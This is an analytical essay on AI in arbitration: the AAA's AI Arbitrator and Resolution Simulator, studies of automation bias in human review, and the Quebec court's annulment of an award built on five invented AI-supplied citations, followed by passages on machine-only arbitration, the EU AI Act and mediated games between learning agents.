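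The client has ten business days to opt in. If he declines and the building contract names the association or its rules, the dispute still goes to ordinary arbitration, and the contractor gets her filing fee back. If the contract has no such clause, the contractor cannot file until both parties sign an agreement to arbitrate. Once the client opts in, he cannot withdraw on his own. The case continues even if he submits nothing, and it normally leaves the platform only if the contractor agrees or the association decides to remove it. The two can also agree to pause the case for up to 30 days to try to settle.

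The association describes the parties as the first level of human oversight, because they check the system's summaries. They can't check how the system weighs the evidence, because only the arbitrator reads that analysis. The client can point out that the system has overlooked his photograph of a cracked tile, but he has no chance to object if it later gives the photograph too little weight.

Accounts differ on when the arbitrator joins the case. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts the appointment before the case summary, while Mondaq's commentary *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts it after the parties have commented. The rules do not specify when it happens. In both accounts, the arbitrator can give input before the system drafts the award. For example, an arbitrator who notices that the client never let the contractor repair the tiles could add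 that to the list of issues, and the system would then analyse it. But there is no hearing, so an arbitrator who suspects that the analysis has left something out has to go back to the submissions to check.

After the award, the contractor has ten business days to ask for corrections. She can have an arithmetic error fixed, but she cannot reopen whether the tiling was defective. The rules also bar her from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify about the case. She can buy copies of documents the association holds, unless it considers them privileged or confidential. She can find out whether the human arbitrator changed the AI's draft only if the association is willing to show her.

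### Fees, speed and the number of cases

Filing costs the contractor $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The client pays nothing unless he brings a counterclaim, which costs another $2,500. Even if the contractor's whole fee went to an arbitrator charging $400 an hour, it would cover only about six hours to read both sides' papers, check the analysis and finish the award. The arbitrator must also issue the award within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments, unless the association grants an extension in exceptional circumstances.

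According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, refined it with expert-labelled examples, and built the platform with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The Mondaq commentary raises the question of how the association reconciles this with the confidentiality that usually covers awards. More importantly for control, training on past awards will tend to make the drafts follow what construction arbitrators have done before, so a party who thinks the usual approach is wrong has to rely on the human to depart from it.

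The association's estimates of the time saved appear to differ. The product page promises resolution 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower than in a traditional documents-only arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's estimate of 30 to 45 days per case instead of 60 to 75. If the low ends of those ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, the time saved is 40–50%, about twice the figure on the product page.

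Neither estimate follows from the deadlines in the rules. The client has ten business days to respond, and the contractor's submission, the client's submission and the contractor's reply may each take ten more. With five days for the award, the total is 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the comment stage, which has no set length. A counterclaim can add another two weeks, and each party may ask for a five-day extension at every stage. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early or if the association starts counting later than the day of filing.

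The savings figures also predate the service. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, the American Arbitration Association attributed savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost to "early testing". The product page now attributes the same figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". Real cases may have confirmed them, but few or no cases were available for some time. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the service had not issued an award as of March 2026, four months after it opened.

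Quinn Emanuel partly blames the requirement that both sides opt in. This is plausible, since a party that owes money often benefits from delay and has little reason to choose the faster procedure. The association extended the service during 2026. In May, Quinn Emanuel described it as limited to construction, but the product page now covers commercial cases too, again only those with two parties and decided on documents alone. The association does not appear to have published how many cases the AI Arbitrator has decided in either field.

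The rules also let the parties agree at the start of a case that the award will be advisory rather than binding. The fee is the same, and the system still drafts the award and the arbitrator still signs it. But neither party may cite an advisory award in a later arbitration or lawsuit, and no court will enter it as a judgment unless both agree.

### Forecasting the award

A party can also get the AI's assessment without involving the other side. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator on 4 March 2026 as a tool that uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". In April the law firm Dechert expected it to open in June, but the association's *Resolution Simulator* page later gave August as the date. The tool covers documents-only construction and commercial disputes, except international cases and those between health insurers and providers.

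In the shop dispute, the contractor would upload her own case and whatever she has of the client's arguments and evidence. She would check the system's list of issues, then receive an analysis with references to the documents and a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part. The association calls the tool neutral by design because it considers both sides' arguments, but the contractor chooses what to upload for both. If she leaves out the client's best photographs, even by accident, the simulated decision will look better for her than the real one would.

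Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* compares the tool with SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. Both parties must consent to SCC Express, and the institute appoints a human neutral by the same criteria it uses for arbitrators. The neutral holds a conference to plan the case, can hear the parties in person, and delivers written findings with reasons within 21 days of receiving the case. The findings are not binding by themselves, but the parties may agree to treat them as a contract or appoint the neutral as arbitrator to confirm them in an enforceable award.

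| | AI Arbitrator | Resolution Simulator | SCC Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to use it? | Both parties | One party | Both parties |
| Who presents each side's case? | Each party its own | The user presents both | Each party its own |
| Who writes the outcome? | The system drafts and a human signs | The system | A human neutral |
| Does it bind? | Yes, unless the parties chose an advisory award | No | Only if both parties agree |

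In the Stockholm service, an advisory assessment can become a binding ruling if the contractor and client agree to it. Unless they have committed themselves in advance, whichever of them did badly in the assessment can decline to make it binding. Either party can also challenge the neutral for bias before the findings arrive. The Simulator has no neutral to challenge, and the client may not know that the contractor has used it.

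Wolters Kluwer describes the Simulator as a tool for use after an arbitration has begun, when both sides' documents are available. The association markets it mainly for use before filing, though it also allows for use during a case. Early use lets one party press for a settlement with a simulated decision before the other has given its side. Wolters Kluwer warns that a richer party could exploit this, and sees the Stockholm rule that both sides must consent as a safeguard.

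### When the forecaster also drafts the ruling

The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, published in June 2026, cautions readers against confusing the association's two products. One helps resolve a dispute between two parties, and the other helps one party plan. The distinction is legally correct, because the contractor can ignore the simulated decision and it has no effect on the client.

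Its practical weight depends on what would happen if the contractor went on to the AI Arbitrator. Suppose the Simulator gives her $26,000, while an arbitrator who worked without the system would on average give her $30,000. Assume that the system would draft the same award from the same papers and that the human arbitrator leaves the draft unchanged with probability *p*. Otherwise, the arbitrator decides independently. The contractor's expected award is then

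26,000*p* + 30,000(1−*p*).

If arbitrators leave half the drafts unchanged, she can expect $28,000, and refusing a settlement offer of $26,000 is worth $2,000 to her before costs. If they leave nine in ten unchanged, she can expect $26,400, and refusing is worth only $400. The simulated decision works much like the suggestion in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's bargaining experiments that influenced the eventual ruling. She may ignore it, as she may any advice, but the closer *p* is to one, the more likely it is to match the award.

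Real forecasts would be less exact. The client's submissions will differ from the contractor's version of them, and a language model can give different answers to the same material. The forecast also matters this much only if both parties then choose the AI Arbitrator. If they both know that the system tends to award about $26,000 and ordinary arbitrators about $30,000, the contractor will refuse to opt in unless the lower cost and quicker payment are worth at least $4,000 to her. So a well-known forecast could leave the AI Arbitrator mainly with cases where the choice of arbitrator made little difference.

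A party has an advantage if only that party has the forecast. The association suggests using the Simulator to test strategies. If the contractor can afford several runs, she can present the tiling in different ways and file the version that got the best forecast. Parties have always rehearsed their cases before colleagues or hired experts, but they could not rehearse before the arbitrator. A client who also buys the tool can do the same, which restores some balance but leads both sides to write for the machine.

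The advisory version of the AI Arbitrator shows how hard it is to keep such a forecast separate from a later ruling. The ban on citing an advisory award prevents it from influencing a second arbitrator. But if the parties refile the same documents for a binding award, the same system will draft both awards, and it can reach a similar result without seeing the first.

Quinn Emanuel report that the association hopes the Simulator will reduce scepticism by letting parties see the technology at low risk. This may work, and a party who has seen several simulated decisions will give better-informed consent to the real procedure. Many people may also first see an AI-drafted award in the Simulator, since the association does not show them the drafts in actual cases.

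### How much the human signature adds

A party would therefore most want to know the probability *p*, but the association does not appear to publish it. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would find it useful to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the system's decision in each case. In March 2026, the Mondaq commentary noted that the association had issued no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

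The association says the arbitrator is "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the system's mistakes before signing, and that the award is the arbitrator's and not the AI's. Arbitrators on these cases receive special training in reviewing machine analysis. In its general guidance of March 2025, as summarised in Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the association also tells arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and to keep complete control of the decision.

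These duties are sensible and make clear who is responsible for the award, but they do not establish who determined it. Even that responsibility is limited, because parties who use the rules agree that neither the arbitrator nor the association can be held liable for anything connected with the case. Such protection is usual in arbitration, where the fear of lawsuits from losing parties would otherwise make the job impossible. But it means an arbitrator who signs carelessly risks little beyond reputation, and the parties are unlikely to find out because they cannot compare the award with the draft.

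The signature also has a legal purpose. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that an award might not be enforceable under the American arbitration statute if no human signed off on it. The association may therefore need a person to sign even if the system never makes a mistake.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which arbitrators reviewed draft awards with known errors, but other professions have tried something similar. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced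 25% and the most experienced 46%.

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the errors. Mistakes should be easier for an arbitrator to find, because an arbitrator has days rather than minutes, must give reasons for the award, and can read arguments from two sides determined to expose each other's weaknesses. But an AI suggestion doesn't change the mammogram itself, whereas the arbitrator sees the dispute through summaries and a list of issues that the system has already organized. If a fluent draft leaves out a relevant clause, the arbitrator has no obvious sign that it is missing.

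### Changing more drafts is not the same as improving them

Evidence from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, suggests that arbitrators would not necessarily decide better by overruling the AI more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. A high override rate would therefore show that the judges were exercising their authority, but not whether their decisions were good.

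Researchers could make that comparison because they could observe whether a released defendant committed some form of misconduct before trial. With a construction award, if the system proposes $26,000 and the arbitrator changes it to $31,000, no later event shows which figure was right. The best available standard is probably another arbitrator's opinion, but arbitrators also disagree with one another.

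*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, especially in decision tasks. Human review is thus most useful where the system is weak and the reviewer knows it. A construction specialist may be good at spotting an implausible repair price but much worse at noticing that a system has misread one of 300 emails.

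The revision rate alone would therefore help show how much control the arbitrators have, but not how good the awards are. Suppose a system gets ten of every hundred awards wrong, and the arbitrators find half of the mistakes and change nothing else. They revise 5% of drafts. If a better system gets five of every hundred wrong and the arbitrators find them all, they also revise 5%. To distinguish these cases, the association would have to know how many mistakes the drafts contained. It could plant mistakes in drafts of old cases and give them to arbitrators who know that tests happen but not when. Or it could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases from the submissions alone.

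An arbitrator who changes one digit of the $26,000 alters the result more than one who rewrites every paragraph but leaves the amount alone. A useful report would therefore count changes in who won and in the amount separately from edits to the reasoning. It would also record how often arbitrators altered the earlier list of issues, since a correction at that stage may make the final draft look as if it needed none.

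The association has instead published a survey of the profession's attitudes, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. Regular users may have learned that it deserves their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. Their greater trust would be reassuring if they also caught more errors, but a problem if they caught fewer.

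### What makes reviewers more careful

The timing of AI support seems to affect how accurately a reviewer judges. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging for themselves.

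Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people followed wrong advice less often if the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before it showed the AI's. These designs worked better than adding an explanation to the AI's advice. Participants also liked these designs least, so a company that chooses by customer satisfaction might reject them.

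The AI Arbitrator's published workflow has no step at which the arbitrator records a view before reading the system's analysis. Adding one would take little technical work. After reading the submissions, the arbitrator would write down who should win on each issue and roughly how much, before opening the system's analysis. The record would show any later change of mind, and the association would learn whether the system had corrected the arbitrator or merely persuaded them. The drawback is that arbitrators would have to read everything first, as they do in an ordinary case, and much of the promised saving presumably comes from reducing that reading. The association could limit the requirement to claims above a certain value, or to a random tenth of cases, which would still produce the missing figures.

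The association could also show the draft to the parties. They know the facts best and have the strongest reasons to look for errors, yet they are the only participants who never see it. If the contractor could point out that the draft overlooks an invoice, the arbitrator would not have to find the omission alone. The association might fairly object that each party would attack whatever went against it, right or wrong, and that this would lengthen the procedure. A losing party who had seen a more favourable draft would also probably blame the human arbitrator for changing it, which might discourage arbitrators from making changes. Giving the parties a short period to identify factual omissions, but not to argue about the result, would avoid some of these problems.

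## The Quebec award annulled for reliance on AI, and the limits of delegation

Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator know that a machine will draft their award. The parties to a 2025 Quebec arbitration had not agreed to this, and the losing side inferred that AI had been used from footnotes whose sources could not be found. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

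### A claim nearly three years late

Centre de Santé Osman provides accommodation for adults under contract to a public health authority in Montreal, which is now part of Santé Québec. It signed two agreements with the authority in August 2019 but did not receive its first resident until July 2022. Osman wanted payment, which it estimated at C$1,225,000, for the time in between because it had officially declared several places available.

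A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, set the procedure for disputes. A home or the association had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, and only the written consent of both the authority and the association could extend that deadline. Osman first asked for the money on 20 August 2021, and the authority confirmed its refusal on 3 November. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024.

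The national agreement required the parties to choose an arbitrator jointly from a list of ten. The authority asked their arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as too late without considering whether the authority owed anything. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August.

### Why the public-policy argument failed

A Quebec court cannot set an award aside for an error of law, and earlier Quebec judges had held that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands. A court can set an award aside only on the grounds listed in the Code of Civil Procedure, which include an invalid arbitration agreement, a party that had no chance to present its case, a ruling on something outside the agreement, a failure to follow the arbitration procedure, and a conflict with public policy. Osman and ARIHQ applied on the last two grounds.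 They had also claimed that Jeanniot denied them a hearing, but withdrew that argument in court.

Osman and ARIHQ based their public-policy argument on a rule in Quebec's Civil Code that forbids parties from agreeing on a limitation period (the time allowed for suing) different from the one set by law. The law allows three years for breach of contract, and they argued that the 90-day deadline unlawfully replaced that period.

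Justice Martin Sheehan gave two reasons for rejecting this. First, an arbitrator's mistake about a rule of public policy is still only a mistake of law, and a court can intervene only if the result itself is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. Second, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause that required a building contractor to notify the project owner of a claim within 120 days. That court reasoned that such a clause sets a condition the contractor must meet before it has a claim at all. The three years for suing start to run only then, so the clause does not shorten them. An arbitrator had reached a different conclusion in another dispute raising the same issue, but this did not help the applicants.

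### Five authorities that nobody could find

The procedural argument succeeded because of the sources that Jeanniot cited for his own legal reasoning.

| Source cited in the award | What it supposedly supported | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Deadlines that extinguish a right rest on freedom of contract | Nobody could find the article |
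| A 2005 Court of Appeal ruling on Montreal's blue-collar union | Such deadlines are valid if clear and reasonable | The reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2011 Superior Court ruling involving Yellow Pages | They are lawful if the parties negotiated them | The reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal ruling involving a school board | They differ from limitation periods | The reference number belongs to another case |
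| A 2018 arbitration award involving the CHU Ste-Justine | An arbitrator had accepted a 30-day contractual deadline | Quebec's legal information service confirmed that no such award exists |

A decision with a number similar to the last one's does exist, but it concerns a 30-day deadline set by the Labour Code, not by a contract.

The health authority objected that without an expert witness, the court could not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI or that the sources were fictitious. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires only proof on a balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers led to unrelated decisions. The award's other citations appeared only in its summary of the parties' arguments, so no real citation supported the arbitrator's own analysis. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the outcome.

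Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. According to Mayer Brown, he said he had written the award himself from his own assessment of the case, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked the authorities.

If he is right, the AI supplied citations for a decision that a person had already made. The invented citations prove that he did not check his sources, but they are weaker evidence about who did the reasoning. The judgment's best answer is the Court of Appeal's observation, quoted by Sheehan, that judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who requests authorities to support a finished text, and never reads them, loses that chance to discover a mistake, even if the argument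 is all his own.

### Where help becomes delegation

Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. He accepted that they may rely on research assistants, clerks, translators and lawyers' notes, and that decision-makers may consult colleagues. Delegation becomes improper when someone else takes control of the reasons or is asked to write them. He based this rule on the parties' right to choose who decides their case, the value of writing reasons, the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations, and public confidence in arbitration.

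The health authority cited Federal Court rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information from applicants' files. Sheehan found that these rulings did not help the authority, because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made each decision. The immigration department also says Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithm.

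Some of the judgment's general remarks about AI are less convincing. It describes computer programs as following a programmed logic to a predetermined result, which fits older rule-based software better than a language model. It also treats anything entered into an AI tool as something the tool may later disclose to other users, although that depends on the provider and settings. But Sheehan did not need either point to reach his conclusion.

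Professional guidelines restrict arbitrators' delegation to AI more than the court did. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, tells arbitrators to avoid delegating even legal research to AI if it could influence their decisions. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center forbids delegating "any part of their personal mandate". Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* finds the same principle in several other institutions' guidance and connects it with an older debate about secretaries who draft awards for arbitrators. Although these documents are not legislation, a court may consult them when deciding what the parties could reasonably expect.

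### Would real sources have changed the result?

A Quebec court will annul an award for a procedural defect only if the defect is serious. The judge considers the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan said the result might be different if an arbitrator had made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. Here he found that the breach had probably affected the award significantly, because a party could reasonably believe that checking the sources would have led Jeanniot to reconsider.

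This was generous to Osman and ARIHQ. An arbitrator who had searched properly could have found the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day clause, which supports the result Jeanniot reached. Jeanniot would have needed better reasoning, because he treated the 90-day deadline as one that extinguishes a right, and Sheehan held that only legislation can create such a deadline. He might well have dismissed the claim anyway, though the other arbitrator's different conclusion is the best evidence that he might not have.

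Courts elsewhere could require more. In England, a party who challenges an award for serious irregularity must show substantial injustice. According to Mayer Brown, this means that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. The ground that succeeded in Quebec closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, most courts applying that provision look for a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. Some ask the objecting party to show that the outcome would have been different, a test ARIHQ might have failed.

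Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and awarded costs. He could not rule on whether the authority owed Osman money. More than four and a half years after its first request, Osman could argue about the deadline again, but the new arbitrator may also rule against it. No appeal appears to have been reported, nor any later ruling that cites the decision.

### A machine's award with accurate citations

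The legal journalist Caroline Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring sign such as an invented case. The Quebec test forbids delegation, but the evidence in the case was of false citations, and either can occur without the other.

| | Real citations | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator reasons and the machine adds sources | Probably permitted, like research help | Jeanniot's account of his own award, which the court annulled |
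| The machine reasons and the arbitrator signs | Forbidden, but very hard to prove | Forbidden, and much easier to prove |

An AI tool that checks every reference against a legal database helps keep invented authorities out of awards. The parties then at least get real law, but the check also removes the evidence of delegation on which ARIHQ relied. An arbitrator who did his own reasoning but cited carelessly could then be at greater risk of annulment than one who left all the reasoning to AI and had the references checked.

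Sheehan treated the secrecy of deliberations as a reason for arbitrators not to delegate, but that secrecy also makes it hard for a losing party to find out whether they did. Mayer Brown recommend that arbitrators keep a record of how they used AI, and that the parties agree on ground rules early in the case. A record would help only if somebody other than the arbitrator could eventually see it. The arbitration institution could store it under seal, and a court could open it if the losing party produced credible grounds for suspicion.

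When an award cites no invented authorities, the evidence that an arbitrator relied on AI may be thin, as in the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*. A claimant who had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, he alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. His evidence was that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and issued a 29-page award shortly after the final written arguments. The claimant also said the award looked machine-written and contained facts nobody had presented at the hearing.

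The last allegation is the most serious, because a ruling based on facts from outside the case is troubling whether a person or an AI wrote it. The others are consistent with an arbitrator who works quickly and likes new software. The court did not have to weigh any of them, because it dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that the case raised no question of federal law and that the amount in dispute did not reach the $75,000 threshold for the other route into federal court. The $40,000 shop dispute would also fall below that threshold, so the contractor or client would have to go to a state court, even though cheap AI rulings are most attractive for small claims like this one.

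Even a court with jurisdiction might not have helped. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that federal law lets courts cancel an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning, and he doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough. ARIHQ's case involved five, so his remark does not settle how an American judge would have treated it. But it suggests that ARIHQ would have had to persuade the judge that the arbitrator had handed over his role, because legal errors alone would not have been enough.

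### When both parties choose the machine

The Quebec ruling protects an agreement that a particular person will decide a dispute. Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby!* that the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 American statute, already allows parties to agree that an AI will decide instead.

Their argument starts from the idea that arbitration is a matter of contract. Section 2 of the Act makes agreements to arbitrate valid, irrevocable and enforceable, and sections 3 and 4 require courts to pause lawsuits and send the parties to the arbitration they agreed on. The Supreme Court has repeatedly told judges to enforce these agreements according to their terms, and has held that the Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration for worse treatment. Parties already choose unusual procedures, including arbitration without a live hearing. Broyde and Mei reason that parties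 who can choose a specialist engineer to decide their case can also choose a machine.

They also quote Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1994 that parties could adopt almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal "or, more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". The quotation supports wide freedom over procedure, but it helps their argument less than they suggest because Posner marks its only example of a non-human tribunal as doubtful.

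Broyde and Mei add that AI makes more accurate decisions than people. They cite, among other examples, an experiment on spotting fake online reviews, in which AI alone was right 86.3% of the time, people alone 54.6%, and people helped by AI 74%. The 480 participants were online workers, and each review had a known correct answer. An arbitrator is not an online worker, and there is no known correct answer to how much defective tiling should reduce a builder's fee, so the experiment is weak evidence about whose award would be better. Their legal argument does not depend on it, because if the contract settles the matter, parties may choose a machine because it is cheap, just as they may choose a human arbitrator because one is available.

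Arbitrus.ai claims that American law permits arbitration by a machine alone, but the company sells that service. No American court appears to have decided whether an award without a human signatory is enforceable.

### Replies to the contractual argument

The first difficulty is that the Act does not clearly define arbitration. According to Bloomberg, legal scholars say that Supreme Court precedents describe it as a process with a written contract, consent and a neutral third party. Broyde and Mei can argue that a machine meets the last requirement, since it is neutral and not one of the parties. Amy Schmitz, who has doubts about awards made without human approval, points out that the lawmakers of 1925 were not thinking about robots. Her point could support either side, because lawmakers who never considered machines did not prohibit them either.

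Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. In California, the state Senate passed a bill on 29 January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton told Bloomberg that the Federal Arbitration Act might override a categorical state ban. Such a law addresses arbitrators who break the parties' agreement by secretly handing a case to a machine. Broyde and Mei instead discuss parties who appoint the machine themselves, so its use carries out their agreement.

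An international business also has to consider where it will need to enforce an award. Under the New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or the procedure was not what the parties agreed. Clear consent to a machine would answer that objection, but a court may also refuse an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. A French court might regard a human arbitrator as essential, or it might read article 1450 as applying only to arbitrations in France and enforce a machine's award from New York. Until courts decide such cases, the winning party bears the risk that its award will not be enforced.

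Consent to a machine-only clause may be weak in consumer contracts. A builder and a shop owner who negotiate such a clause have chosen it, but someone who clicks through a phone company's terms has usually not read it. Yet one of the main authorities for Broyde and Mei's argument is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the Supreme Court enforced a consumer contract's ban on class actions. If courts enforce machine-only clauses as firmly, the company will choose the arbitrator and the customer will learn about it when the dispute starts. Customers could still use defences that apply to any contract, such as fraud or duress. According to Bloomberg, the American Arbitration Association expects its own tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, though a human arbitrator would make the final decision.

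Agreeing to let AI decide will also leave parties very limited room to annul the result, as Arbitration Matters concludes from the Quebec ruling. Suppose Osman and the health authority had appointed an AI, and it had issued Jeanniot's award with the same five invented sources. Osman could no longer complain that the wrong decision-maker had ruled, and it could not rely on the legal errors because a court may not correct them. Its best argument might be that the parties had agreed to a reasoned award and that reasons based on invented law do not count as reasons. The Court of Appeal has upheld the annulment of an award that lacked reasons, but an award with bad reasons would be harder to annul.

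A careful contract could fill this gap by requiring the AI to cite only sources that both parties can open, letting each party object to a draft, and giving a human arbitrator power to hear appeals on the law. Each safeguard adds cost, and a company that writes the contract for its customers has little reason to offer them all.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than arbitral awards. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific case. The list also includes AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, meaning mediation, arbitration and other procedures outside the courts. An introductory recital limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

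An arbitration award plainly has such effects. A signed settlement does too, so the entry may cover an evaluative mediation system. It is less likely to cover software that only schedules meetings or transcribes what people say. The duties for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight, and the Act includes a specific warning that the people overseeing a system may rely too much on its output.

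These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even after the duties begin, a breach will not automatically annul an award, because national arbitration law will still set the grounds for annulment. But the required records could provide the evidence that was missing in *LaPaglia*.

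### Why a suggestion gets less scrutiny

Suppose Jeanniot had been a mediator and had told Osman that its claim was hopeless, citing the same five sources, and suggested that it settle for C$20,000. If Osman had signed the settlement, nobody could ask a court to set aside Jeanniot's advice, because it would not have bound anyone. Osman would have to challenge the settlement as a contract, perhaps by arguing that it had been misled by false information, and confidentiality rules might prevent it from using what the mediator said.

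| | A mediator's suggestion | An arbitrator who secretly delegates | A machine both parties chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a party refuse the outcome? | Yes, before signing | No | No |
| Is wrong law a ground for challenge? | Only if it makes the settlement contract invalid | Generally no | Generally no |
| Is reliance on AI a ground for challenge? | Not by itself | Yes in Quebec, if serious and provable | Probably not, unless the law requires a human |

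The difference makes sense because a party who doubts a suggestion can check it and decline, which leaves less need for a judge to check it afterwards. That protection might have worked for Osman, which had lawyers and more than a million dollars at stake, since looking up five references takes minutes. But the client in the shop dispute may have no lawyer, may not know which database to search, and may face $8,000 in costs if he refuses. An invented precedent could lead him to agree to pay more than an arbitrator would have ordered, and the settlement would usually stand.

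The protection on the other side is also limited. The court annulled ARIHQ's award for reliance on AI, not for errors of law, and a better AI system might have left no evidence of its use. But ARIHQ had a recognised procedure for complaining, three months in which to use it, and a judge with power to annul the award. A loser who misses that deadline may get another chance to object when the winner asks a court to enforce the award, unless the money has already been transferred without a court's involvement.

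## Escrow and automatic enforcement

People can have a good reason to let a system move their money before they can object, because advice cannot get them out of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the renovation has not yet started. The contractor can do careful work or cut corners where the client will not look, and the client can pay in full or invent defects. If both are honest, each gains 4, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, that person gains 6 and the other gains nothing. A mediator can recommend honesty, but each still gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

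*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) analyses the kind of mediator that *CoopEval* uses. This mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their move, and defects for a player who hands over alone. If the client leaves while the contractor stays, the client's payoff therefore falls from 4 to at most 1. "Strong" in the title refers to a further condition, that no group of players can all do better by leaving together.

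Neither party has to join, so the mediator may go unused. If each expects the other to stay out and cheat, neither gains anything by joining.

### How learning agents respond

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on software agents that learn by trial and error, each seeking only its own reward. Without a mediator, agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma ended up cooperating less than 1% of the time. With one, they handed over their move to it about 96% of the time. The mediator also learned by trial and error, seeking to maximise the total reward of the agents that joined. It learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both had joined and about 1% of the time when only one had, very close to Monderer and Tennenholtz's rule.

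Larger groups are harder because an outsider can profit from the members' cooperation. In one of the games, three agents can each keep one unit or put it into a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that always contributes for its members once two have joined therefore gives the third a reason to stay out. If it contributes only three times in four when just two have joined, the outsider's average gain falls to 1, no more than it would gain by joining. Discouraging outsiders this way also lowers the members' average gain, from 1/3 to 1/4. When Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator to account for these incentives, agents in groups of ten joined 96% of the time, up from 16%.

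They also varied how long agents had to stay after joining. In a repeated game with three agents, average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.48 when agents could leave after every step to 0.99 when they had to stay for ten steps. However, this mediator's only aim was its members' total reward, while a company that runs an escrow service also has its own profits to consider.

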